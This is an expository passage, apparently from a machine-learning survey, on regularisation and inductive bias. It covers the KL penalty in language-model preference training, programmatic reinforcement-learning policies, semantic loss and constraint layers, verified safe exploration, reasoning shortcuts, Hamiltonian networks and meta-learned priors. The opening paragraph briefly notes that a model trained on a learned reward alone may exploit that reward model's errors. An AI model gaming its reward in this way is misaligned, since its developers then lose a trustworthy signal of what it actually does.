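Developers of language models use a similar penalty when they train a model to produce replies that people prefer. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts those preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a language model trained on this reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

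average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives reply y, and β is the strength of the penalty. The reference π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over replies sampled from π, and it is zero when π and π_ref are identical. If two policies add Gaussian noise of the same variance σ² to their actions, the KL divergence between them is the squared distance between their average actions divided by 2σ², so Cheng and colleagues' penalty has the same form.

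We can find the best policy exactly. Writing r(y) for the reward, the objective is

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*),

where π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Only the last term depends on π, and it is largest when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore the reference model with every reply's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled. With three possible replies, the result looks like this:

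| Reply | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 54.9% | 0.04% |
| B | 1 | 9% | 40.6% | 90.0% |
| C | 1 | 1% | 4.5% | 10.0% |

Reply B stays nine times as likely as C for any β above zero. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the general rule that the optimum keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among replies with the same reward. The penalty is therefore a regulariser in the usual sense, because it selects among solutions that do equally well. Without it, any split between B and C would be optimal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then no longer depends on the original model, so training can destroy the model's existing abilities.

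The optimum also keeps some of the reference's faults, since it gives some probability to any harmful reply that the reference sometimes gives. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) concludes that near the optimum, making such replies rarer lowers the penalised reward. Conversely, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a reply with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the optimum. Language models rarely give a reply a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be so small that training never samples the reply.

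Developers can't list every possible reply, so they estimate the penalty from the tokens that the model samples. For each token, they usually subtract β(log π − log π_ref) from the reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that adding this log ratio to the loss and differentiating it does not generally give the gradient of the KL divergence. For tokens sampled from the current model, that derivative averages to zero, so the penalty would not, on average, pull the model towards the reference. For example, with two possible tokens of probability p and 1 − p, the derivatives of their log probabilities with respect to p are 1/p and −1/(1 − p), and weighting them by the probabilities gives 1 − 1 = 0.

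Even when implemented correctly, the penalty constrains some parts of a model's output more than others. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) divides a model's reasoning into long stretches of sampled text and short decisions. The penalty adds up over tokens, so it grows with the length of the text but stays small for a decision. For example, if the log ratio averages 0.01 over 500 tokens of text, it adds up to 5. Doubling the probability of a one-token decision adds only 0.69 when the model makes that decision, although it may change the model's behaviour much more. The paper argues that training can therefore change a model's decisions more freely than its wording.

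Anyone with the reference model's weights can calculate the probability it gives to any reply, and so measure how far the trained model has moved from it. But the reference model is a large network that nobody can read. The KL penalty therefore penalises movement away from a precisely defined function whose properties we mostly don't know, whereas an engineer can say what a hand-written controller does in each situation.

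### A language as the hypothesis space

In programmatic regularisation, the trained policy can be a program. Someone first writes a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose grammar determines which programs the learner can search. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these restrictions as a form of regularisation. In the terms used earlier, the grammar is a restriction bias, because it rules out every function it can't express.

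Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a grammar for driving a car in TORCS. In slightly simplified form it is:

```
P ::= target − latest reading
I ::= sum of (target − reading) over the last five readings
D ::= previous reading − latest reading
C ::= c1·P + c2·I + c3·D
B ::= c0 + c1·sensor1 + ... + ck·sensork > 0  |  B and B  |  B or B
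E ::= C  |  if B then E else E
```

Each line lists what a symbol can stand for, with vertical bars between the options. C is a PID controller, a standard engineering device designed to hold one sensor reading at a target. It responds to the current error (P), the accumulated error (I) and the latest change (D). B is a condition on the latest sensor readings, and E is a whole program. The learner can choose the sensors, the constants and the number of branches. It can't produce a program that multiplies two sensor readings or responds to something that happened ten readings ago.

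The program that the search found for the accelerator uses only two of the 29 sensors. The target engine speed is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise, in the simulator's scaled units. Both branches use the constants 3.97 for P, 0.01 for I and 48.79 for D.

We can work out by hand what this program does. Suppose the car is in the centre and the engine speed has just risen from a steady 0.39 to 0.40. The current error of 0.04 contributes 0.16 to the acceleration and the accumulated error only 0.002, but the change contributes −0.49. The total is −0.33, so the program eases off although the engine is still below its target. When the engine speed changes, the program mainly resists the change, which we might not have guessed from the two targets.

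Finding good programs is hard because changing one symbol can change the reward irregularly, and there is no gradient to follow. Verma and colleagues therefore trained a neural network first and searched for a program that imitates it. The search tries programs similar to the current one, shorter ones first, and fits their constants. It then runs the best program and records what the network would have done in the situations the program reached. These records are needed because an unfinished program may steer the car towards a wall, and the network's own laps contain no examples of how to recover.

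The resulting programs drove more slowly than the networks but more smoothly, and they tolerated more noise and transferred more easily to tracks they had not trained on. Verma and colleagues took this as a sign that a well-designed grammar can act as a regulariser.

### Alternating between networks and programs

Imitation works badly if the network's strategy doesn't fit into a short program. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called PROPEL, which keeps the network close to something the language can express. It repeats these steps:

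1. Start with a program π.
2. Train a network f so that the combined action π(s) + λf(s) earns more reward, keeping π fixed and λ small.
3. Run the combined policy, record its actions, and search for a program that imitates them.
4. Run the new program, record what the combined policy would have done in the situations it reached, and refit the program to all the records. Repeat this a few times.
5. Discard the network and return to step 2 with the new program.

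In step 2, the program is a control prior for the network. Steps 3 and 4 are a projection, which replaces the combined policy with a nearby one in the allowed set. The final result is a program with no neural part. A theorem bounds how much worse the programs are on average than the best one in the language. Errors in the projection and the gradients add to this bound but don't accumulate from round to round. The theorem assumes that the cost function is convex in the policy, which is unlikely to hold for a racing car.

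The table gives the median lap time in seconds over 25 runs and, in brackets, the share of runs that crashed. "Imitation only" is the 2018 method.

| Track | Hand-written controller | Network | Imitation only | PROPEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 (0%) | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) |
| E-Road | 323 (0%) | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 244 (0%) | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) |
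| Ruudskogen | 340 (0%) | crashed (68%) | crashed (68%) | 125 (16%) |
| Alpine-2 | 403 (0%) | crashed (92%) | crashed (92%) | 257 (16%) |

Programs trained by imitation alone crashed exactly as often as the networks they copied. PROPEL was slower than the networks on the three easier tracks, but it also finished the two on which most networks failed. Part of this success comes from starting with the hand-written controller in the first column. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from trained networks instead, it failed on several tracks.

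The accelerator program that PROPEL found closely resembles the one from 2018. Both switch between two engine-speed targets depending on whether the car is near the centre line, and PROPEL's targets are 0.45 and 0.39. Two different searches arrived at nearly the same policy, which suggests that the language strongly constrains the result.

The choice of language also affects performance. With decision trees as the programs, PROPEL was faster on all five tracks, but it crashed more often on three of them and transferred less well to new tracks.

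Verma and colleagues also tested each policy on the four tracks it had not trained on, which gave 20 combinations of training and test track. The typical PROPEL program finished a lap in 10 of them and the typical network in 2. But most networks trained on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2 hadn't learned those tracks either, so their failures on other tracks are weak evidence about generalisation. Among policies trained on the other three tracks, the typical program finished a lap in 5 of 12 combinations and the typical network in 2.

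### Searching with neural stand-ins

A grammar can also express a preference among the programs it allows. Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, gave each grammar rule a cost and looked for the program that minimises

λ · (sum of the costs of the rules used) + prediction error.

This resembles the description-length objective, but uses rule costs instead of the hypothesis's length in bits. The number of possible programs grows very fast with program size, so trying each one soon becomes impractical.

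Their method, NEAR, builds programs from the top down and estimates early whether a partial program, such as "if ? then ? else ?", is worth finishing. It puts a small neural network in place of each missing piece and trains the whole program on the data. A large enough network can imitate any code that could go there, so no completion should have a much lower error than the program with networks in it. Suppose the best complete program so far has a total of 0.40, which is its error plus a penalty for the rules it uses. If a partial program has a penalty of 0.15 and an error of 0.30 with the networks in place, any completion will have a total of at least about 0.45, so the search can skip them all.

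If the stand-in networks never overestimate the remaining cost by more than ε, the search returns a program whose total cost is within ε of the lowest possible. Meeting this condition requires nearly the best weights for each network, which training may not find. The networks only guide the search, and the final program contains none of them.

### Reading a learned program

Shah and colleagues tested NEAR on videos of two mice in a cage. An expert had labelled each frame by behaviour, and the program had to recognise sniffing from measurements such as positions, velocities and the distance between the mice. One learned program, with its numbers rounded, was:

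```
for each frame:
    if 0.0217·distance − 0.2785 > 0
    then 3.74 + small weights · accelerations
    else 1.82 − 0.2143·distance
```

The first line applies the same rule to every frame separately, so the program's output for one frame can't depend on earlier frames. The condition in the second line is true when the distance is more than about 12.8 in the dataset's units, so the last line covers mice that are close together. Its score falls from 1.82 at a distance of zero to 0 at 8.5 and −0.93 at 12.8. If a high score means sniffing, the program classifies very close mice as sniffing.

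The third line is harder to interpret. Shah and colleagues take it to mean that mice further apart are sniffing if their accelerations are similar. But its constant of 3.74 is higher than any score in the last line, and the weights on the accelerations are all below 0.006. Unless the accelerations are very large numbers, distant mice would nearly always count as sniffing.

The "if" also differs from an ordinary one because it blends both branches to make the program differentiable. The "then" branch gets a weight of σ(β · condition) and the "else" branch gets the rest, where σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharp the choice is. At a distance of 50 with zero acceleration, an ordinary "if" would give 3.74. With β = 1, the blend gives 69 per cent of 3.74 plus 31 per cent of −8.89, or −0.16, which reverses the verdict. The blend approaches an ordinary "if" only as β becomes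 large (the paper states the limit the other way round), and the printed program doesn't include β. Someone who reads the program as normal code can therefore misread what it computes.

This program was 87 per cent accurate, close to the 89 per cent of a recurrent network. The average over three runs was lower, at 82 to 83 per cent depending on the search method. Accuracy is also a poor measure for this task. Programs found by plain enumeration averaged 85 per cent, but their F1 score, which combines the share of real sniffs found with the share of reported sniffs that are real, was 0.22. NEAR's programs averaged 0.37 to 0.45, and the recurrent network averaged 0.48. When the task was to recognise which basketball player has the ball, NEAR's best average accuracy was 91 per cent and the recurrent network's was 95 per cent. One of those programs in effect computes the distance between the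 players and the ball, which is a sensible way to identify who has it.

The setting λ controlled program length as intended, but a shorter program wasn't always a better explanation. With λ = 8, the search for a program to detect sniffing returned one that only averages the mice's positions over ten frames. According to Shah and colleagues, it labels behaviour as sniffing when the intruder mouse is near the right side of the cage and both mice are near the bottom. Its F1 score was 0.22, compared with 0.46 for a longer program found with λ = 1. With the stronger preference for simplicity, the search had selected a shortcut based on where sniffing tended to happen. A biologist could see this from the code and reject the program. The longer program also contained a position term, and Shah and colleagues found it harder to interpret.

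### Whether programs generalise better

The claim that programs transfer better to new situations rests largely on comparisons with neural networks. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) repeated several of these comparisons but trained the networks differently, and much of the programs' advantage disappeared.

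Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that programs coped with new tracks in TORCS because the programs drove slowly. The original reward encourages speed along the track and penalises moving sideways or away from the centre. They halved the weight on speed and trained new networks. On G-Track-1, the new networks averaged 77 seconds a lap, compared with 54 for the earlier networks and 61 for the 2018 programs. Of the new networks that had learned this track, 76 per cent also completed one unseen track and 69 per cent completed another. All the new networks that had learned Aalborg completed both of its test tracks. With the original reward, every network in the 2018 study had crashed on all four test tracks.

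However, many of the new networks never learned their training track. Only 13 of 30 runs succeeded on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. Counting every run, about a third or fewer of the networks completed any given unseen track, whereas all three of the 2018 programs did. The result shows that a network can generalise here, but not that training one is as dependable as searching for a program. The new networks also had a very small L1 penalty, so the reward may not be the only thing that helped. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the programs would also have failed on new tracks if the search had been better at finding fast programs.

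Their second test used Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid. In 2021 Dweep Trivedi and colleagues had trained programs and networks on small grids and tested them on grids of 100 by 100 cells. Karel's language only lets a program check things such as whether the next cell is clear, but one of the networks received the whole grid as input. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited view as the programs, plus its own last action. The last action helps because, on a staircase, the nearby cells can look the same on the way up and on the way down. The average scores on the large grids, where 1 is perfect, were:

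| Task | Programs | Network, whole grid | Network, limited view and last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Mark four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvest markers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The simple network matched or beat the programs on the first four tasks, and all the methods failed on harvesting. Limiting the inputs was not enough by itself, since a more complex recurrent network with limited inputs scored at most 0.37. Still, the results suggest that much of the useful bias in Karel's language came from limiting a policy's inputs rather than from the form of its programs. An engineer can give a network the same bias by removing inputs.

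The third task, driving out of a parking space, did not settle the question. The gap between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. Programs in the form of small state machines succeeded from 26 per cent of starting positions in training and 16 per cent in the test, while the networks' success rate fell from 86 to 18 per cent, so neither method was reliable. The networks were slightly better on average in the test, but two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test positions, and none of the 15 networks did.

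Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have a real advantage on tasks that need a data structure networks struggle to learn, such as a stack or a queue. They also think programs are generally easier to interpret, prove things about, and reuse in larger programs. They criticise common benchmarks for not testing the tasks on which programs should do best.

### Programs written by language models

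Rajabpour and colleagues illustrated such a task with a maze of wide corridors and few walls, where the simple strategy of following a wall no longer works. They used FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes a program, an automatic test scores it, and the best programs go into later prompts as examples. The language model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5-Coder, wrote policies in Python.

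After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced a breadth-first search. This textbook algorithm keeps a queue of cells to explore, starting with the agent's own. It repeatedly takes the first cell from the queue and adds that cell's unvisited neighbours to the end, so it reaches nearer cells first and finds a shortest path. The program scored 1.00 on mazes of both 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells, while a recurrent network scored 0.09 and 0.11 respectively.

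The comparison has the same flaw that Rajabpour and colleagues found in earlier work, because the two policies had different inputs. The prompt gave the language model instructions for reading the positions of all the walls and the goal, and the program used these positions to plan the whole route before moving, while the network had only the limited view. The result also comes from a single run of FunSearch, which Rajabpour and colleagues present as a proof of concept.

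The bias here has a different source than in PROPEL or NEAR. A grammar for PID controllers excludes most policies, but Python can express any algorithm, so the preference for some programs over others comes mainly from the language model, whose training data probably includes many examples of breadth-first search, and from the prompt, which specified a policy that works for every starting position. Nobody can read this preference in the model's weights, just as nobody can read the reference model in a KL penalty. But FunSearch returns code, so a programmer can see that its route search applies to a grid of any size, which a test on ten mazes couldn't establish.

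## Rules and physical laws as penalties or built-in constraints

Sometimes we know a rule that every correct answer obeys, even though we can't write a program that finds the answer. A route between two places can't have gaps, and a pendulum slowed by friction can't gain energy. We can penalise a network during training for breaking such a rule, or we can build the network so that its outputs always obey the rule.

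### A penalty for breaking a rule

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a penalty that encourages a network's yes-or-no outputs to obey a rule. The network gives each output a probability of being true. The semantic loss is −ln P, where P is the probability that outputs drawn independently with these probabilities obey the rule.

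Suppose the rule is that exactly one of two outputs is true, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. Then

P = 0.7 · 0.8 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.62, and −ln P ≈ 0.48.

The loss is zero only when one output has probability 1 and the other 0. If the probabilities start at 0.7 and 0.2, gradient descent raises the first and lowers the second, even if the second output is the true one, because the rule doesn't determine which of them is true.

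Semantic loss therefore pushes the network towards a confident guess, which helps when most training examples have no labels. On handwritten digits with only 100 labelled images, it raised accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent. Accuracy reached 96.3 per cent with an older penalty that rewards confidence without using any rule, so most of the gain probably came from rewarding confidence. When every image had a label, semantic loss made almost no difference.

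The loss depends only on which answers obey the rule, not on how we write the rule. Penalties based on fuzzy logic, which replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic, can change when we write the same rule differently. One common version gives our example a score of 0.65 if we write the rule as "A or B, but not both", but 0.59 if we write it as the equivalent "A without B, or B without A".

P is a sum with one term for each permitted answer, and a complex rule can permit a vast number of answers. Xu and colleagues therefore compile the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses calculations the terms have in common. The time to compute the loss is proportional to the circuit's size, but some rules still need a very large circuit.

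### What a low penalty leaves open

Semantic loss is more useful when the rule is hard to learn from examples. Xu and colleagues trained networks to find the shortest path between two points on a small grid with some connections missing. The rule required the selected connections to form an unbroken path between the points. On new grids, semantic loss raised the share of outputs that obeyed the rule from 7 to 70 per cent. In a second task, the network predicted how people would rank four kinds of sushi, and the share of outputs that were valid rankings rose from 3 to 55 per cent. Even with the penalty, many outputs in both tasks still broke the rule.

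A lower penalty on the training data doesn't guarantee better results on new inputs. If a network with a single input obeys a rule everywhere, we can make it break the rule between two neighbouring training inputs by adding a tall, narrow tent-shaped function, built from three ReLUs, to one of its scores. Its loss and penalty on the training data stay exactly the same. We can also calculate semantic loss on unlabelled inputs, which makes the gaps smaller, but some inputs will always lie between the ones we used.

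### Changing a rule's strength after training

The weight of an ordinary penalty stays fixed once training ends. In the method of Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, the user can still change it afterwards. The model has two encoders, one for the data and one for the rule, and a final network that makes a prediction from both. A number α between 0 and 1 multiplies the rule encoder's output, and 1 − α multiplies the data encoder's. The same number weights the training objective:

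α · (rule penalty) + ρ(1 − α) · (prediction loss),

where ρ brings the two terms to a similar scale at the start. Each training batch gets a random α. Seo and colleagues mostly draw it from a distribution that puts nearly two thirds of the values within 0.01 of either 0 or 1, so the model learns both extremes well. After training, the user picks any α without retraining.

The method also works for rules that have no convenient formula. For example, if a higher price shouldn't increase sales, training can raise the price slightly in the input and penalise any increase in predicted sales.

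Seo and colleagues tested it on a double pendulum with friction, where the rule is that the predicted next state can't have more energy than the current one. On validation data, predictions obeyed the rule more than 90 per cent of the time once α was above 0.6. On the test data, the same setting gave 80.2 per cent, compared with 71.6 per cent for an ordinary fixed penalty tuned to the same 90 per cent target.

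The parameter α controls the rule's influence, but the same α can produce different rates of compliance on different data. For about 60 per cent of predictions to satisfy the rule, α had to be 0.2 on the validation data and 0.4 on the test data. A user who needs a particular rate has to measure it on data like those the model will be used on. This is easy because checking the energy rule doesn't require knowing the true next state.

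The best α also gives some information about whether a rule is useful. In sales forecasts, the price rule lowered the error for goods whose sales fell clearly when prices rose, and the best α was higher where this link was stronger. For goods with a weak link, a model without the rule did slightly better. When Seo and colleagues applied a trained model to goods whose sales tended to rise with price, the best α was 0.

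In a third test, the model predicted heart disease under the rule that higher blood pressure means higher risk. It trained on a group in which many patients didn't fit this pattern, and the rule only increased the error for that group. In a new group of mostly typical patients, the error fell steadily as α rose to 1, and kept falling until α reached about 1.4, outside the range used in training. Finding the best α this way requires labels for the new group, which a hospital might not have.

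### Layers that can't break the rule

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replaced a network's last layer with one that gives every forbidden answer a probability of exactly zero. For an input x and an answer y, it computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x).

Here q is a probability that depends on the network, and c is 1 if the answer obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the sum of q · c over all answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. With the earlier probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the two permitted answers have q = 0.56 and q = 0.06, so Z is 0.62 and the layer returns 0.90 and 0.10. If the outputs are independent, Z equals P in the semantic loss.

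Ahmed and colleagues compared the layer to semantic loss on the grid and sushi tasks, and on finding the route with the lowest total weight across maps from the game *Warcraft II*. The table gives the percentage of test outputs that obeyed the rule and, in brackets, the percentage that were exactly right.

| Task | No rule | Semantic loss | Constraint layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | 7.0 (5.6) | 75.2 (28.5) | 100 (37.6) |
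| Sushi rankings | 2.7 (1.0) | 69.8 (15.0) | 100 (20.8) |
| Warcraft routes | 56.9 (55.0) | 61.2 (59.4) | 100 (78.2) |

The layer guarantees that its output satisfies the constraints for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. It doesn't guarantee that the output is correct, and on the small grids 62 per cent of its outputs were valid paths but not the shortest. On the Warcraft maps, many of the wrong routes had almost the same path cost as the best one.

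The guarantee also covers only the layer's output, not the network beneath it. Training with the layer minimises −ln p for the correct answer, which equals −ln q + ln Z. Giving less probability to forbidden answers does not in itself lower this loss. Semantic loss instead adds a multiple of −ln Z, which falls as the network gives more probability to permitted answers. If q were 0.056 and 0.006 for the two permitted answers, with the rest of the probability on forbidden ones, the layer would still return 0.90 and 0.10. Someone studying the network without its last layer might find no sign that it had learned the rule.

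The time for each prediction grows with the product of the sizes of two circuits, one for q and one for the rule. Ahmed and colleagues put the size of the rule's circuit for the Warcraft maps at 10¹⁰. *Casper* (2026) proposes a layer based on projection, which generally means moving a point to the nearest one in a permitted set. Its stated goals are to guarantee that outputs obey the rule, to handle large problems, and to require no engineering for each new problem beyond writing the rule.

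### Proving safety for any network

For systems that act over many steps, we usually want to rule out whole sequences of events, such as a robot eventually hitting a wall. Verifying that a neural network never causes such a sequence is very slow, but we can avoid the problem by putting a small program around the network. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe such programs, whose output is correct whatever the network returns. To prove this, we assume the network could return any output and check that the program is safe for every one.

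Suppose a robot is d metres from a wall, and the network proposes moving a metres towards it. The robot may overshoot by up to 0.1 metres, but it stays still if we tell it to stop. The program is:

```
a = network(d)
if a + 0.1 <= d then move a
else stop
```

If the check passes, the robot moves at most a + 0.1 metres, so it doesn't go past the wall. If the check fails, the robot doesn't move. The argument covers every number a, so it holds whether a comes from a trained network, an untrained one or a random number generator.

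*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) uses this form to keep agents safe throughout training. A backup program replaces "stop", and the check uses a set of states φ. This set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and the backup program always keeps the agent inside it, even in the worst case. The agent takes the network's action if every state it could lead to is in φ, and otherwise uses the backup. Either way the agent stays in φ, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The proof holds for any network, so each training step can change the network freely.

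A backup program that is too cautious can prevent the agent from learning good behaviour. Anderson and colleagues therefore replace it from time to time with one that imitates the current policy, much as PROPEL does, and prove the new program safe before using it. The backups divide the states into regions and apply a linear formula in each, which makes them simple enough for a verifier to check. The best verifiers of the time couldn't check any network from these tasks within half an hour.

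The verified method was compared with two standard learning algorithms, one of them designed for safe learning, on ten control tasks such as driving around an obstacle or following another car. Each algorithm broke the safety condition during training on eight tasks, in the worst case an average of 9,906 times per run. The verified method performed about as well as or better than the algorithm without safety constraints on seven tasks. It did better on four tasks than a version that kept its original backup program.

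Searching for new backups took an average of 87 per cent of the training time on eight of the tasks. On one task, the search took about seven hours, while training the network took 16 minutes.

The proof depends on an accurate model of the environment, which Anderson and colleagues built by hand for each task and kept fixed during training. If the robot in the example can really overshoot by 0.2 metres, a proposed move of 1.1 metres can pass the check when the robot is 1.25 metres from the wall, but the robot could then travel 1.3 metres and hit the wall. The safety condition can also be incomplete. A proof that the robot never hits the wall doesn't rule out hitting a person standing in front of it. Anderson and colleagues warn that non-expert users may trust such a proof too much, because correct safety conditions are hard to write.

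Within these limits, the method shows whether the agent can do one particular kind of harm, but not which safe actions the network prefers or why.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

In a common design, a network predicts concepts from images, such as which digit each image shows, and a fixed rule computes the answer from those concepts. The network might seem easier to understand because the rule gives each of its outputs a name, but correct answers do not guarantee that the concepts are correct.

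The simplest counterexample uses XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. A network reads two images that each show a 0 or a 1, and training only checks the final answer. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, each answer is still correct:

| True digits | XOR | Network's reading | XOR of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
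| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Emanuele Marconato and colleagues have studied this problem under the name "reasoning shortcuts". *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines a shortcut as a mapping from true concepts to reported ones that is optimal for training but changes at least one concept. More examples of the same kind don't help with XOR, because the table already contains every combination. A constraint layer wouldn't help either, because the wrong reading doesn't break any rules.

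The error matters when someone treats the concepts as an explanation or reuses the network with another rule. If we replaced XOR with addition, the network in the table would read two zeros as ones and output 2.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which are ways to exchange concepts without breaking any rule. Addition can have these symmetries if the training data contain only some of the possible sums. The paper gives a problem with four digits in which a network can exchange 1 and 2 and still satisfy every constraint. This would happen, for example, if both digits appeared only in the sum 1 + 2 = 3. The paper also constructs a case that meets a condition meant to tell concepts apart but still allows shortcuts in which three or more concepts change places in a cycle, so checking only whether two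 concepts can be exchanged doesn't rule out shortcuts.

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts as well as final answers. In the XOR example, one image labelled as a 0 is enough to rule out the reversed reading, provided the network treats other zeros the same way. *Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) uses one labelled example per concept together with prototypes, which are reference points to which the network compares new inputs. In tests on DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with logic programs, the average F1 score across the concepts rose from 4 to 96 per cent on a task with handwritten digits and from 25 to 94 per cent on one with geometric patterns.

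These gains are large for so few labels, but someone has to know the concepts in advance and label an example of each. The theoretical argument that prototypes reduce the number of shortcuts also depends on the network's internal representations forming clusters. Scoring the concepts requires labelled test data too, since the accuracy of the final answers can't reveal a shortcut.

### Why Hamiltonian networks work

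Physical laws can also go into the architecture. In mechanics, the Hamiltonian H gives the total energy of a system from its positions q and momenta p, and it determines how both change:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

A Hamiltonian neural network learns a function Ĥ from recorded motion and uses these equations to predict what happens next. The predicted motion keeps Ĥ constant, because

dĤ/dt = (∂Ĥ/∂q)(∂Ĥ/∂p) − (∂Ĥ/∂p)(∂Ĥ/∂q) = 0.

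Hamiltonian neural networks often predict better than neural ODEs, which learn the rates of change directly. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) found that energy conservation, the usual explanation, does not account for this advantage.

The network conserves its learned energy function, which differs from the true one. Suppose a weight on a spring has true energy (q² + p²)/2, and the network learns (q² + 1.1p²)/2. If the motion starts at q = 1 and p = 0, both functions equal 0.5. When the weight passes through q = 0, the learned energy is still 0.5, but the true energy of the predicted state is about 0.45. The energy rule of Seo and colleagues used the correct energy formula but was only a penalty.

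In the experiments of Gruver and colleagues, the violation of true energy grew over time in both Hamiltonian networks and neural ODEs. Its size depended on how accurate the predictions were overall. At the same accuracy, the Hamiltonian networks conserved energy no better than the neural ODEs.

Gruver and colleagues then tested whether the advantage came from the Hamiltonian form of the equations. For the systems they studied, a set of equations has this form exactly when its derivatives satisfy a certain symmetry condition, so they trained a neural ODE with a penalty for violating that condition. Even at its best strength, the penalty barely improved long predictions, and in the more complex systems the models that satisfied the condition most closely tended to predict worse.

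Most of the advantage of Hamiltonian networks came from a simpler assumption, called second-order structure. Position changes at a rate given by the velocity, so the network only has to learn the acceleration. Many Hamiltonian networks include this assumption because they separate kinetic from potential energy. When Gruver and colleagues gave neural ODEs the same structure, the neural ODEs matched Hamiltonian networks on many systems.

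The remaining gap appeared in systems described by angles, such as a chain of pendulums. There the energy has a much shorter formula than the acceleration, so the energy is easier to learn. For pendulums made of springs and described by ordinary coordinates, the two formulas are about equally complex, and the gap disappeared.

Gruver and colleagues recommend keeping only the second-order structure. On systems with friction, this simpler model matched an extended Hamiltonian network with many more parameters. On simulated walking robots and similar systems, where contact and motors change the energy, the simpler model did best, and ordinary Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs.

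The simpler model, however, is no longer guaranteed to conserve any energy function, even a learned one. It also needs positions and velocities as separate inputs, so Gruver and colleagues had to modify the standard robot simulations to provide them. The second-order structure also didn't help on two further systems, a pendulum with magnets and a rotor, where plain neural ODEs made the best predictions.

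## Instilling a chosen prior through generated training data

A program can also shape what a network learns without becoming part of the network. Someone writes a program to generate learning tasks, then trains an ordinary network on those tasks before training it on real data. The program is the prior because the tasks it frequently generates are the ones the network should learn most easily.

### A distribution over languages

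McCoy and Griffiths (2023) applied this idea to language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. (The work appeared in a journal in 2025, but the numbers here come from the 2023 preprint.) They wanted a network that favours formal languages with short definitions. Their program builds definitions at random from a few parts, which can join two pieces, choose between them or repeat one.

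The definition plus(AB, 0, 0.5), for example, starts with AB and adds each further copy at the front with probability 0.5, so it produces AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The definition plus(AB, 1, 0.5) instead inserts each new copy between an A and a B, so it produces AB half of the time, AABB a quarter and AAABBB an eighth. Another part, synchrony, makes two stretches of a string match. Definitions with more parts are less probable.

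A prior that works for choosing between definitions can be useless for generating tasks. In 2022, Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi built a Bayesian learner that searches for the definition that best explains a few strings. When McCoy and Griffiths sampled 10,000 languages from its prior, 94.4 per cent contained only one string. A network would learn almost nothing from these languages, so McCoy and Griffiths wrote their own set of parts.

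### Learning where to start

They then used meta-learning to find initial weights that make chosen functions easy to learn. Dorrell and colleagues had used it to find functions that a network already learns easily.

The method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), copies the network, trains the copy on some strings from one language, and measures its loss on other strings from that language. It then adjusts the original network's weights so that the next copy would do better. If the copy takes a single training step, MAML looks for the initial weights θ that minimise the average over languages of

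L_test(θ − η∇L_train(θ)),

where η is the learning rate.

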